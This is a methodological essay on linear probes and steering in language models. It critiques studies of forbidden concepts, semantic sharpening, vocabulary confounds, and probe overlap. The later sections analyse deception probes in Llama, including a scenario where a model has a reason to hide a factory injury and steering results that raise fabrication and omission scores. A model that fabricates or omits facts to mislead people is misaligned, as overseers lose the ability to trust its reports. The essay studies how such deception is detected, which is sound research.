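The researchers wrote 136 requests about 17 concepts, such as "Describe an arctic environment", and tested each under five conditions. One condition leaves the request unchanged. The other four add an instruction, which in this example is to include a white bear, to avoid mentioning a white bear, to avoid mentioning or alluding to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or to avoid mentioning something unrelated, such as flowers. The researchers trained logistic probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect each concept. The table shows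 the average probability that the probes assigned to the concept.

| Tokens averaged | Layer | Concept absent | Told not to mention it | Told to include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | 0.761 |
| Tokens of the concept | 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| Tokens of the concept | 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |
| Last token only | 3 | 0.389 | 0.667 | 0.366 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that forbidden concepts remain easy to recover from the model's activations. The probe's probability for a concept was generally highest when the model was told to include it, somewhat lower when the model was told to avoid it, and much lower when the concept was absent. They acknowledge that this isn't a true white bear effect, which would require a forbidden concept to be more active than a requested one.

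The second row of the table suggests a simpler reason for the high scores, which is that the probe is detecting the concept's name in the prompt. Layer 0 comes before any attention, so an activation there depends only on its own token. The two instructions have identical scores because both contain the words "white bear", and the averaged tokens include those words. This doesn't show that the concept persists while the model writes its answer, which Lindsey and the replications measured by reading only the tokens of the sentence. The results are therefore compatible with Gemma's near-baseline reading when it was told not to think about a word.

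In the last row, the forbidden concept scores much higher than the requested one. This looks like a true white bear effect, but the distance between the concept's name and the last token could account for the difference. In the study's example prompts, "Do not mention white bear." ends right after the name, whereas "Include white bear in the description." continues for three more words. This distance could matter at layer 3 because information has had little chance to travel between tokens by then.

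The training data included hard negatives, which are examples close in meaning to the concept that don't name it. For the white bear, one is "A large animal moved through the snow." They prevent the probe from separating the examples just by recognising arctic scenes or animals in general. However, in the examples the paper prints, all the positives name the bear and none of the negatives do. Hard negatives make the name an even better clue, so they may push the probe towards detecting the word instead of the meaning.

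The indirect instructions show that the probes don't rely on the name alone. Averaged over layers, Llama's score was 0.553 when the prompt only described the forbidden concept, compared with 0.138 when the concept was absent and 0.772 when the model had to include it. The scores for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B fell in the same order. This is evidence that the probes respond to meaning, and the hard negatives strengthen it. One of them mentions an "arctic predator", so the probe was trained to reject a phrase much like the descriptions it later accepted. But the averaged tokens again include the description itself, so the scores may reflect only the model's representation of what the description means.

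Ramnauth and Scassellati measured how similar each written answer was in meaning to the concept, which doesn't depend on which tokens were averaged. Answers written under a direct ban on the concept were slightly closer to it than answers to the plain request, by 0.012 in matched pairs. The researchers interpret this as the forbidden concept leaking into the text. But average similarity rose more when something unrelated was forbidden, from 0.275 for the plain request to 0.299, compared with 0.284 when the concept itself was forbidden. The small increase under the direct ban may therefore come from having any prohibition in the prompt.

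These averages also cover different kinds of answers. The researchers removed answers that named a forbidden concept, and 33 of the 408 answers under the direct ban are missing from the analysis, so the reported rate of zero mentions probably reflects this exclusion. In the other conditions, they kept answers that named the concept being measured, which made up 10.0% of answers to the plain request and 12.3% of those with an unrelated ban. Removing these answers would lower the averages for both conditions and could change which condition is closest to the concept.

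## Separating semantic sharpening from artefacts

When an instruction raises a concept's reading, as the instruction to think about aquariums does, the cause may be the concept's meaning or just the presence of its name in the prompt. Semantic sharpening occurs when a concept's reading rises, or better separates texts with the concept from texts without it, because of the concept's meaning rather than wording, position or scale. The literature has no agreed definition of the term. The closest published claim is in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), which reports that semantic information becomes easier to separate in deeper layers and under prompts that elicit structured reasoning, even when the surface content stays the same. Keeping the content the same prevents new differences in wording between the groups, but a reasoning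 prompt could still make the model carry forward more of the existing differences, which would also improve separation.

### A higher reading and better discrimination

A concept's average reading can rise while the reading becomes less informative. Suppose that without an instruction, texts about a concept score 0.02 higher on average than other texts, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.02. With the instruction, the gap grows to 0.03 and the standard deviation to 0.04. Then d′ falls from 1.0 to 0.75 and AUROC from 0.76 to 0.70.

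Some separation scores can rise without any change in how well the probe discriminates. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed mean-difference directions for 17 concepts through the layers of 29 models, and scored the separation at each layer as

S = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances within the two groups. The denominator includes the variance in every direction, even those the probe ignores, so S is roughly the d′ of a random direction. Suppose the means differ by 2 in one of 4,096 coordinates and every coordinate has a variance of 1. The probe's d′ is 2 and S is 0.031. If the variance of the other 4,095 coordinates halves, S rises by 41% while d′ stays at 2.

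An instruction might also raise the readings of all concepts. To find out how much of a rise is specific to the target, researchers can read unrelated concepts from the same activations and compute

specific rise = (target after − target before) − average of (unrelated after − unrelated before)

If the target rises from 0.030 to 0.050 and the unrelated concepts rise from 0.010 to 0.025 on average, the rise specific to the target is 0.020 − 0.015 = 0.005, and the other three quarters of its rise is common to all concepts.

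Whether the remaining 0.005 is meaningful depends on how much the rises vary across the unrelated concepts. If those rises are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.008, about a quarter of the unrelated concepts rise by more than the target does. The subtraction removes only shifts that add the same amount to every reading. If the instruction instead multiplied every reading by 5/3, the target would go from 0.030 to 0.050, but the unrelated concepts would reach only 0.017. The specific rise would then be 0.013, even though only the scale had changed. A change of scale doesn't affect d′, so it is worth reporting d′ alongside the specific rise.

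### The concept's name, before and after it appears

The simplest artefact is the trace of the concept's name that attention carries to later tokens. Comparing a mention-only prompt with a no-mention prompt measures its size. A stricter test is to read the activation before the name appears, because each token in these models receives information only from earlier ones. Gangloff (2026) did this for mathematical concepts in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*. In questions such as "Is ℤ an abelian group?", Gangloff read the activation at ℤ, the symbol for the integers, which comes before the words "abelian group". The mean difference between objects that belong to a structure and objects that don't gave a direction that classified new objects with an AUROC of 0.82–0.89, using test readings that the structure's name can't have influenced.

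A probe's reading can also rise because the model is about to write a word for the probed concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that each vector typically favours output words associated with its emotion. The vector for "desperate", for example, favours "desperate" and "urgent".

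To measure this overlap, Gangloff compared each concept vector with a writing vector, the direction that most increases the model's output score for the concept's name. For emotions, the average cosine between the two vectors was 0.06 in a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.09 in one with 32 billion. For mathematical concepts, the median was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger. Moving an activation by 1 along the writing vector therefore raises an emotion's reading by less than 0.1 on average, so anticipation would have to be very strong to explain a large rise. This may not hold for Lindsey's vectors, which come from just before the model starts to talk about a word, whereas Gangloff's come from the ends of passages about a concept.

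Another test for anticipation is whether the rise lasts until the final layer, where the activation is about to become a prediction. In *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, the replication on 14 open models, Qwen3-14B's reading for "mirrors" returned to baseline by the final layer, while its reading for "denim" stayed above baseline. A return to baseline suggests the model isn't about to write the word, but it could have considered the word in earlier layers and then settled on another. The researchers checked whether readings fall at the layers where the model becomes confident in the next token. They found at most a weak relationship, significant in only two models, so the reason for the fall remains unclear.

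### Offsets, scale and depth

Concept vectors can share a large component that makes their readings rise together, and its size depends on what the researcher subtracts when building them. Gangloff built vectors in several ways and measured how high texts about one structure score on the vector for its parent (a more general structure that includes it, as rectangles include squares) and on the vector for an unrelated structure. The table gives each score as a share of what texts about that vector's own structure score, for a model with 7 billion parameters.

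| Subtracted from the concept's average | Mean cosine between concept vectors | Score on parent | Score on unrelated structure | AUROC, parent against unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of non-mathematical texts | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Average of general mathematical texts | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Average over all concepts | 0.00 | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.90 |

When the baseline is texts on subjects such as history and cooking, every vector mostly represents mathematics in general, so an instruction that only made the activations more mathematical would seem to sharpen every concept. Subtracting the average over all concepts removes this common part. The remaining 0.76 for parents shows why the specific rise depends on which unrelated concepts are chosen. If they include close relatives of the target, a real rise in the target will raise them too, and subtracting their rise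 will remove most of the target's.

Subtracting the mean activation made the Gemma 3 cosines usable, but it works only if the very large coordinates are constant. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would also handle those that vary, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) objects that the individual coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. This seems slightly too strong, because the model's normalization step treats each coordinate separately, and *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites evidence that unusually large coordinates go together with large weights in that step.

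Subtracting the mean can also create an apparent improvement. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) uses a correlation to score how faithfully a language model represents demographic groups. Subtracting the mean raised this correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 over all groups, but lowered it within each of the three types of group it tested. The paper concludes that the overall gain came from aligning the scales of different types, "not sharpening signal within them".

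A change in the activation's length can also make the cosine misleading. In Gemma's later layers, the don't-think prompt raised the cosine but left the projection close to its baseline. Reporting the cosine, projection and length together reveals such cases.

Layers are hard to compare because a concept's direction changes with depth. Henry divided each model into regions around the layers where separation peaks. Across 493 combinations of concept and model, the directions at the start and end of the main region had an average cosine of 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would give about 0.970. A direction built at one layer can therefore give a lower reading at another even though the concept is just as separable there. Henry describes the rotation as part of how a model assembles a concept. Gangloff's control suggests a more general cause, because vectors built from random sets of texts,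 which represent no concept, changed from layer to layer as much as the concept vectors did.

Depth also explains the apparent advantage of taking directions after the rotation finishes. Henry found that directions taken just after a region outperformed directions from the layer of peak separation in 341 of the 493 cases. They outperformed directions from control layers at a similar depth in only 263 cases (53%), which is indistinguishable from chance.

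### Vocabulary shared by training and test texts

A probe can appear to follow a concept because its training and test texts use the same words. To measure this, Gangloff had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write up to 90 short texts about each concept without naming it, though 38% of the texts named it anyway. Gangloff built one set of concept vectors from the activations at the texts' last tokens and another from counts of the words and word pairs in the texts. The activation vectors separated a concept's texts from all others with an average AUROC of 0.72–0.79 over most of the network, while the word-count vectors reached 0.98.

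This comparison favours the word counts, because they cover the whole text while the activations come from a single token. Averaging the activations over all tokens raised their AUROC to 0.95–0.97. But averaging the tokens' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them, gave 0.90–0.91. Much of the improvement therefore came from vocabulary.

Gangloff then compared only texts with similar word-count scores. Last-token activations separated these texts with an AUROC of 0.59–0.64, and averaged activations with an AUROC of 0.76–0.80. But the matching was coarse, and word counts still separated the texts with an AUROC of 0.86, so remaining differences in vocabulary, rather than anything the model adds, could explain both results.

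Gangloff also tested whether the vectors reflect how mathematical structures are related. Texts about one structure scored higher on another the more closely the two were related, but the vectors did not show which of the two includes the other. The word counts gave the same pattern. Once Gangloff removed the part of the scores that word counts could predict, the remainder no longer depended on how closely the structures were related.

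*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the effects of vocabulary and meaning, using three sentences in each test. In one example, the first sentence describes a motorcycle parked inside a building, the second expresses the same fact with "the building" as its subject, and the third copies the first but changes "inside" to "outside".

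Each test uses three sentences, the first two of which mean the same. A layer passes if those two are closer to each other than either is to the third. With random distances, it would pass a third of the time. The researchers tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce vectors for comparing texts, using 4,752 sets of image captions and 125,000 sets of factual prompts. Errors occurred throughout the networks, though less often in later layers. The two models trained for comparing texts were nearly perfect on the factual prompts, where the misleading third sentence usually names a different person or thing, but did poorly on captions in which only an attribute or a relation changes.

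Shared words may not be the only cause of these errors. A motorcycle inside a building and one outside it have a lot in common, so even a distance based entirely on meaning might put the two sentences close together. The study is a strong warning about cosines between whole activations but a weaker one about probes, because a probe reads only one direction and could ignore the shared words.

Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to recover the current token from its activation. The probes did best in early layers and worst around the middle, then partly improved in later layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani report a simpler pattern across 25 models, in which word identity weakens with depth. The middle layers in Rizwan and colleagues' study also had the most errors on the three-sentence tests. So similarity at a layer may still follow wording more than meaning,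 even if a probe can barely recover the words from it.

Shared vocabulary can distort measures of meaning. Researchers had a language model write texts that reuse a document's words without summarising it. BERTScore, which uses a model's activations to compare the meaning of two texts, rated these at least as highly as the correct summary in 64% of cases. Word overlap had a smaller effect when the researchers edited facts stored in a model. The edits changed the most likely next token for 56.6% of unrelated prompts with similar wording and 49.3% of those with different wording, so most of the side effects occurred even without the overlap.

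### Tests that separate meaning from wording

| Test | What changes | What could still explain a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | The concept's name | Tokens shared by the two words, or the same surrounding text |
| Translation | Nearly all the words | Topic, names, numbers and punctuation |
| Description that avoids the name | The name and its tokens | Other words typical of the topic |
| Word with two senses | The meaning, while the word stays the same | Neighbouring words that reveal the sense |
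| Concept held out of training | The concept | A property that the examples of all concepts have in common |

Synonyms are the easiest test to run, but a model may treat two words as similar because of their spelling. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao studied 17 languages in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient* and found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 exaggerate the similarity of words that share tokens. Synonyms should therefore share no tokens with the original name. Including unrelated words that do share tokens with it also helps, since their readings should not rise.

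Translation removes more of the wording. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, used it to isolate meaning in DeepSeek-V3. For each English sentence with activation x, they averaged the activations of its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. They then removed the direction of this average, t, from x:

x′ = x − (x·t / ‖t‖²) t

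For syntax, they did the same with an average over English sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence but different meanings. The table shows how often a sentence's own paraphrase was among the three nearest paraphrases, and how accurately a linear classifier identified the part-of-speech sequence.

| Average removed | Own paraphrase in nearest three | Sequence identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
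| The sentence's translations | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Another sentence's translations | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sentences with the same syntax | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Sentences with a different syntax | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The fall to 0.66 depends on the sentence's own translations, since removing another sentence's translations has almost no effect. The translations share few words with the English sentence, so this is good evidence for a component that doesn't depend on English wording. Each figure comes from the best layer for that row, so the fall at the layer where the unaltered activations did best was at least as large as the table shows.

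But a translation keeps the original sentence's topic. A sentence about obeying rules may be easy to match with its paraphrase simply because few other sentences are about rules, and removing a "rules" component would make the match harder. Testing finer distinctions would require translated versions of Rizwan and colleagues' misleading sentences. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) averages sparse autoencoder latents over translations for a similar purpose, but its dataset is small and the paper calls for validation.

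A translation test can also miss real sharpening. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found that how much very different languages share concepts inside a model depends heavily on the model's training. If a probe's reading rises in English but not in Turkish, the model may represent the concept differently in Turkish.

Acevedo and colleagues found that paraphrases were most similar in the middle layers of DeepSeek-V3, whereas Rizwan and colleagues found that performance on tests of meaning often dips in the middle layers of models. A uniform change of scale can't explain the first result, because the similarity measure uses only the ranking of distances between sentences. The difference may be due to which models were tested. In Gemma 3 12B, which both groups tested, Acevedo and colleagues found that similarity peaked earlier and then dipped. Researchers looking for sharpening therefore can't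 assume that the middle layers represent meaning best in every model.

Descriptions that don't name the emotion remove the trace of its name without changing the language. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 such scenarios, including one about a user who has lost their savings and received an eviction notice, and the vector for the intended emotion generally responded strongly. But words like "eviction" are strong cues to the topic, so the researchers also used templates in which only a number changes, such as a message from a user who has taken some quantity of Tylenol for back pain. According to Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, the fear reading rose as the dose became unsafe.

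The number itself is the only part of the wording that could explain that rise. Ruling out a simple response to large numbers requires some templates in which a larger number is good news. Anticipation is harder to rule out because the researchers took the reading just before the model's reply. The fear reading might be high because the model is about to write an urgent warning. The "loving" vector was also active in all 12 scenarios, which Sofroniew and colleagues connect to the model's tendency to give empathetic replies.

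The reverse test keeps the word but changes its meaning. For example, a vector for the algebraic structure called a ring should respond to a sentence about the ring of integers but not to one about a gold ring. A word-count classifier would probably pass this test too, because neighbouring words such as "integers" and "gold" indicate the sense. A harder version would use the same sentence in both cases and establish the sense a paragraph earlier.

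Gangloff's study includes 35 concepts with everyday names, such as ring and field, but uses them for another purpose. Their vectors were easier to match with their names than those of technical concepts. At layer 40 of the larger model, the right name ranked first out of 12 in 32% of cases, compared with 19% for technical concepts. Gangloff had expected the everyday names to be harder to match, because a writing vector for "ring" favours the word in every sense. The difference may be partly because many technical names have several tokens, and Gangloff could use only the first.

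Researchers can test whether a probe has learned something more general than the vocabulary of its examples by holding concepts out of training. Gangloff wrote 2,604 statements that an object is or isn't an example of a structure, and trained logistic probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probe for each structure was trained without any statements about that structure. The hardest cases were near misses, such as S₃, which is a group but not an abelian group. On these, the AUROC was about 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for the 32-billion-parameter model. A probe trained on word counts scored 0.20, so the wording of the statements can't explain the result.

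This probe detects whether a statement is true, a property that statements about any structure can share, so it doesn't show that the vector for a particular structure represents that structure's meaning. When Gangloff used the ordinary concept vectors to decide which objects belong to a structure, their AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.67, no better than word counts. Texts about S₃ even scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers, which do form an abelian group. A higher reading on that vector could therefore reflect the topic of group theory rather than the model treating the object as an abelian group.

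## Measuring the effect of one probe on another

Gangloff's "abelian group" vector may partly detect the topic of group theory, which vectors for other kinds of group would detect too. Probes for safety concepts could overlap in the same way, so a researcher with one probe for instructed deception and another for unrequested deception will want to know whether they detect the same thing. Four common ways to check are to compare the probes' directions, correlate their readings on the same texts, test each probe on the other's data, and push activations along one probe's direction to see how the other's reading changes.

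### The cosine between two directions

The cosine u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) requires only the two directions. To find its chance level, let u point along the first coordinate and let v be a random direction of length 1. The cosine is then the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates sum to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the typical size of a chance cosine is

1/√d

For 8,192 dimensions this is 0.011. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution and notes that over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within three times this size.

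Luikham compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose activations have 8,192 entries. Every system prompt described a scenario and a fact, and the user asked about the fact. In the instructed setting, the system prompt told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate (assert something false) or to omit relevant information. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt gave the model only a reason to deceive. For example, an assistant that compiles a factory's safety logs learns that reporting an injury would lead to heavy fines. A language model then labeled each spontaneous response as honest, fabricated or omitting information.

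Luikham built mean-difference directions from the response tokens at layer 35 of 80. The cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008.

Luikham compares these cosines with 0.011, which is too low a baseline for directions built from activations. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimated that their activations from a similar Llama model have fewer than 100 effective dimensions, because most of the variance lies along a few directions. Suppose two mean differences contain nothing but sampling noise from activations with covariance Σ. Their typical cosine is about

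1/√D, where D = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

D is a common measure of effective dimension. If D is 100, the chance level is 0.1. The cosines of 0.519 and 0.435 are still far above that, but 0.052 is below it, even though it is nearly five times the simpler baseline. *SteerCheck* (2026) includes an even stricter baseline, which draws random directions within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most. Two such directions have a typical cosine of 1/√8, or 0.35.

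A high cosine can also come from a shared confound. Suppose two unrelated concepts each raise their own coordinate by 1, and both contrast sets have a confound that raises a third coordinate by 3. The directions are then (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), with a cosine of 0.9. Conversely, two probes that detect the same concept can have a low cosine if each has its own confound. Their directions might be (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), with a cosine of 0.1.

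Luikham checked for one confound by removing the "setting direction", which represents the difference between the instructed and spontaneous settings, from both deception directions. If two directions of length 1 have cosine c and components a and b along the removed direction, their new cosine is

(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If the two deception directions have equal components along the setting direction, removing it lowers their cosine similarity. For example, components of 0.3 would reduce the cosine from 0.519 to 0.471. If only one direction has a component of 0.3, the cosine rises to 0.544. Luikham found that it rose, so the setting direction was making the two deception directions less similar and can't be the reason they resemble each other.

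Another remaining confound is that both directions could partly represent a mismatch between the prompt and the response. Every prompt states the relevant fact, and deceptive responses contradict it or leave it out. The low cosines at the last prompt token fit this explanation, because the response has not started at that point.

### The correlation between readings

Two probes can give similar readings even when their directions are perpendicular. Over texts whose activations have covariance Σ, the correlation between the readings is

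r = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their readings correlate at 0.98 because both mostly measure the first coordinate. Each reading has a variance of 100 + 1 = 101, and their covariance is 100 − 1 = 99, so the correlation is 99/101. The directions (1, 10) and (−1, 10) are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98, but their readings are uncorrelated because their covariance is −100 + 100 = 0.

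The chance level again depends on the effective dimension D. For two random directions u and v, the covariance uᵀΣv has an average square of about tr(Σ²)/d², while the two variances average tr(Σ)/d, so the typical correlation is also about 1/√D. In the two-coordinate example, D is 1.02, so almost any two directions give strongly correlated readings, positive or negative. The chance level also depends on the number of texts, since sampling error alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.1 with 100 independent texts.

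The choice of texts can create a correlation between unrelated probes. Suppose one probe detects deception, another detects a formal tone, and all the deceptive texts are formal. Each probe separates the deceptive texts from the honest ones with a d′ of 4, and within each group their readings are uncorrelated. If the groups are the same size and each reading has a variance of 1 within a group, the difference between the group means adds 4²/4 = 4 to each reading's variance and to their covariance. The correlation over all the texts is therefore 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8. Calculating the correlation within each group as well would show that the 0.8 comes from the choice of texts.

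### Transfer from one condition to another

Training a probe on one condition and testing it on another measures whether its direction still separates the classes. Accuracy also depends on whether its threshold still works. Chance level is an AUROC of 0.5, or an accuracy of 1/K with K equally common classes, though random directions can score far above or below these values.

Unlike the cosine and the correlation, transfer can be asymmetric. Suppose deception raises the first coordinate by 1 whether it is spontaneous or instructed, and the instruction to deceive also raises the second by 3. With independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, the mean difference is (1, 3) for instructed deception and (1, 0) for spontaneous deception. The spontaneous probe has an AUROC of 0.76 on instructed deception, but the instructed probe has an AUROC of only 0.59 on spontaneous deception,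 because it puts most of its weight on the second coordinate, which contains only noise in the spontaneous setting.

Luikham found an asymmetry in this direction with logistic regression probes at layer 35.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, response | Instructed, response | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, response | Instructed, response | 0.980 | 0.999 |
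| Spontaneous, response | Spontaneous, response | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, response | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 0.530 | 0.604 |

The gap between 0.980 and 0.893 is partly because spontaneous deception is harder to detect, even for a probe trained on it. Transferred probes retain 98.0% of the accuracy of probes trained on the test setting in one direction and 95.6% in the other, though the 95.6% is for the best combination of token positions. With three classes (fabrication, omission and honesty), probes trained on instructed responses correctly classified 99.5% of honest spontaneous responses but only 39.3% of omissions and 16.4% of fabrications. Luikham says that these probes did no better than chance, but their average accuracy of about 0.51 is above the one third expected from guessing. They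 classified most responses as honest, so a poorly placed threshold may explain some of the failure.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the more obvious traces of instructed deception. The difference may also come from the labels. A judge labelled spontaneous responses by their content, but instructed responses were labelled by the instruction given, so the probe trained on instructed responses could rely on traces of the instruction.

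The fourth row of the table is the best evidence against the mismatch explanation. The probe in that row was trained on activations recorded before any response existed, so it can't have learned to recognise a response that contradicts the prompt. It still separated deceptive from honest spontaneous responses with an AUROC of 0.918. This result depends on the layer, since the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.500 at layers 20 and 25.

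Failed transfer doesn't prove that two concepts are separate. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes transferred well between these but had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which Llama-3.3-70B abandoned its original answer to agree with a user. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. The researchers conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes didn't capture it.

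That conclusion is weakened by the fact that one direction can detect two kinds of lie that have nothing in common. For example, if one kind changes only the first coordinate of the activations and the other changes only the second, the direction (1, 1) detects both. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction could combine unrelated directions in this way. Training a probe on some kinds of lie and testing it on a kind left out of training would be a better test.

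Correlation and transfer are closely related. Ying and colleagues trained a reference probe on each test dataset and measured how strongly its readings correlated with those of a probe trained elsewhere. This correlation, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why. If the transferred probe has a d′ of s on the new data, and the best possible probe separates that data almost perfectly, then

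r ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

Since s also determines the AUROC, a correlation of 0.45 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and 0.71 to 0.92. The relationship was nearly linear in every model and type of data tested, explaining at least 93% of the variance, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. With mean-difference probes, the figure fell to 79%. The calculation needs labelled data from the new condition, which could be used to measure the AUROC directly, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

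### Transfer between prompting regimes

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested transfer across a grid of conditions. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model hides one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies learned to give helpful clues, and others learned to refuse attempts to extract the word. The training data was either all from the game or half from the game and half from ordinary conversations. The researchers recorded activations while the model gave a hint, resisted a request to reveal the word, thought about the word without revealing it, or processed a fixed neutral reply such as "I understand."

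The researchers combined two training styles, two data mixtures and four prompting regimes into 16 conditions. At each of four layers, they trained a probe to identify the hidden word in one condition and tested it in the other 15. With five possible words, chance accuracy was 20%. They report high accuracy across conditions and conclude that information about the word is broadly accessible. The neutral replies are a useful control because their text is the same for all five words.

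But each hidden word belongs to its own fine-tuned models, so a probe could succeed by identifying the model instead of the word. Three of the 15 test conditions change only the prompting regime and take activations from the same five models as the training data. The other 12 are a stronger test because they use different models, but the two training styles share much of their data and could leave similar traces. In a related experiment, probes identified the model's word with at least 98% accuracy while it answered unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?" Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that those probes may be detecting a signature of the fine-tuned model. One could rule this out by giving the words to a single unmodified model in its prompt and testing the probes on that model.

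### Adding one direction and reading another

An intervention adds a direction u to an activation h, with step size α, and reads the result along v:

(h + αu)·v − h·v = α(u·v)

Adding a direction u to an activation h with step size α immediately changes the reading of a probe with direction v by α(u·v). Removing a unit direction u subtracts (h·u)u from the activation, which changes the reading by −(h·u)(u·v). If u and v both have length 1, the chance level for an added direction (the root-mean-square change when u is random) is α/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For a step of 10 in 8,192 dimensions, this is 0.11.

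At the layer of the intervention, this measure gives no information beyond the cosine. Researchers can use the same arithmetic to cancel the overlap. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) collects the dot products between probe directions in a matrix G. If the vector a lists how much of each direction to add, the readings change by Ga, so a desired change t requires a = G⁻¹t. For example, if unit directions u and v have a cosine of 0.5, adding 1.33u − 0.67v raises u's reading by 1 and leaves v's unchanged.

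Later layers can behave differently because they process the altered activation. The residual stream carries αu forward, but each attention module and MLP also changes what it adds. If Δ is the sum of those changes, the later reading changes by α(u·v) + Δ·v. The probe for a concept may also point in another direction at a later layer. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that removing one of two perpendicular directions still changed how strongly later layers expressed the other. No simple formula gives the chance level for later layers, so researchers need to estimate it by running random directions of the same length through the model.

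Large steering steps can give misleading results. Gangloff took texts about 12 mathematical concepts and steered the activations along the vector for each concept's parent. On average, the parent's reading moved more than its relatives' readings and much more than those of unrelated concepts, but its median rank among 136 concepts was only between 17th and 48th. A large negative step should lower the parent's reading, but it raised the readings of all concepts. A step that large probably disrupts the activations in general, so the resulting changes are weak evidence of how concepts are related.

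*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tests for interactions by intervening with two directions at layers 5 and 10, swapping their order, and measuring how much the result changes. The difference was 0.719, compared with an average of 0.915 for 100 random pairs, and the paper interprets the lower value as a sign of independent pathways. But 8% of the random pairs scored at least as low, so the evidence is weak despite the reported p-value below 0.0001. Moving a direction that has little effect also changes the result little, whether or not the pathways are independent.

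### Spillover between personality concepts

In *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), Harada and Hamada measured how often an intervention on one concept changes the reading to another. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. A linear probe at layer 16 predicted each statement's trait. For each trait, they selected the 30% of MLP units that responded most selectively to its statements. They then set the units for the target trait to very high values (boosting), the units for the statement's true trait to very low values (suppression), or both.

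The targeted success rate is the share of statements that the probe then assigns to the target trait. Spillover is the share it assigns to any trait other than the target or the original. Boosting produced little or no spillover. Suppression produced mostly spillover, and its targeted success rate was about a quarter of its spillover rate. If each changed label were equally likely to be any of the four wrong traits, that ratio would be one third, so suppression removes the original trait without favouring the target. Combining the two was most effective, with targeted success above 80% for some traits and low spillover.

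These rates probably understate the overlap between traits. The probe outputs only the highest-scoring trait, so an intervention could raise another trait's score considerably without counting as spillover. The researchers also used the same 60 statements to select units that responded to one trait and not the others, and they report no comparison with randomly chosen units. When the model had to name the trait itself, control was weaker and spillover was more common, often towards extraversion. Extraversion's units also overlapped more with those of several other traits.

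### The opposite asymmetry in steering

Luikham steered the model with both deception directions but judged the responses instead of reading the other probe. The table shows deception scores, from 0 to 100, after adding directions taken from the last prompt token. The instructed prompts here told the model to be honest.

| Prompts | Type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
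|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Spontaneous | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Instructed | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Instructed | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

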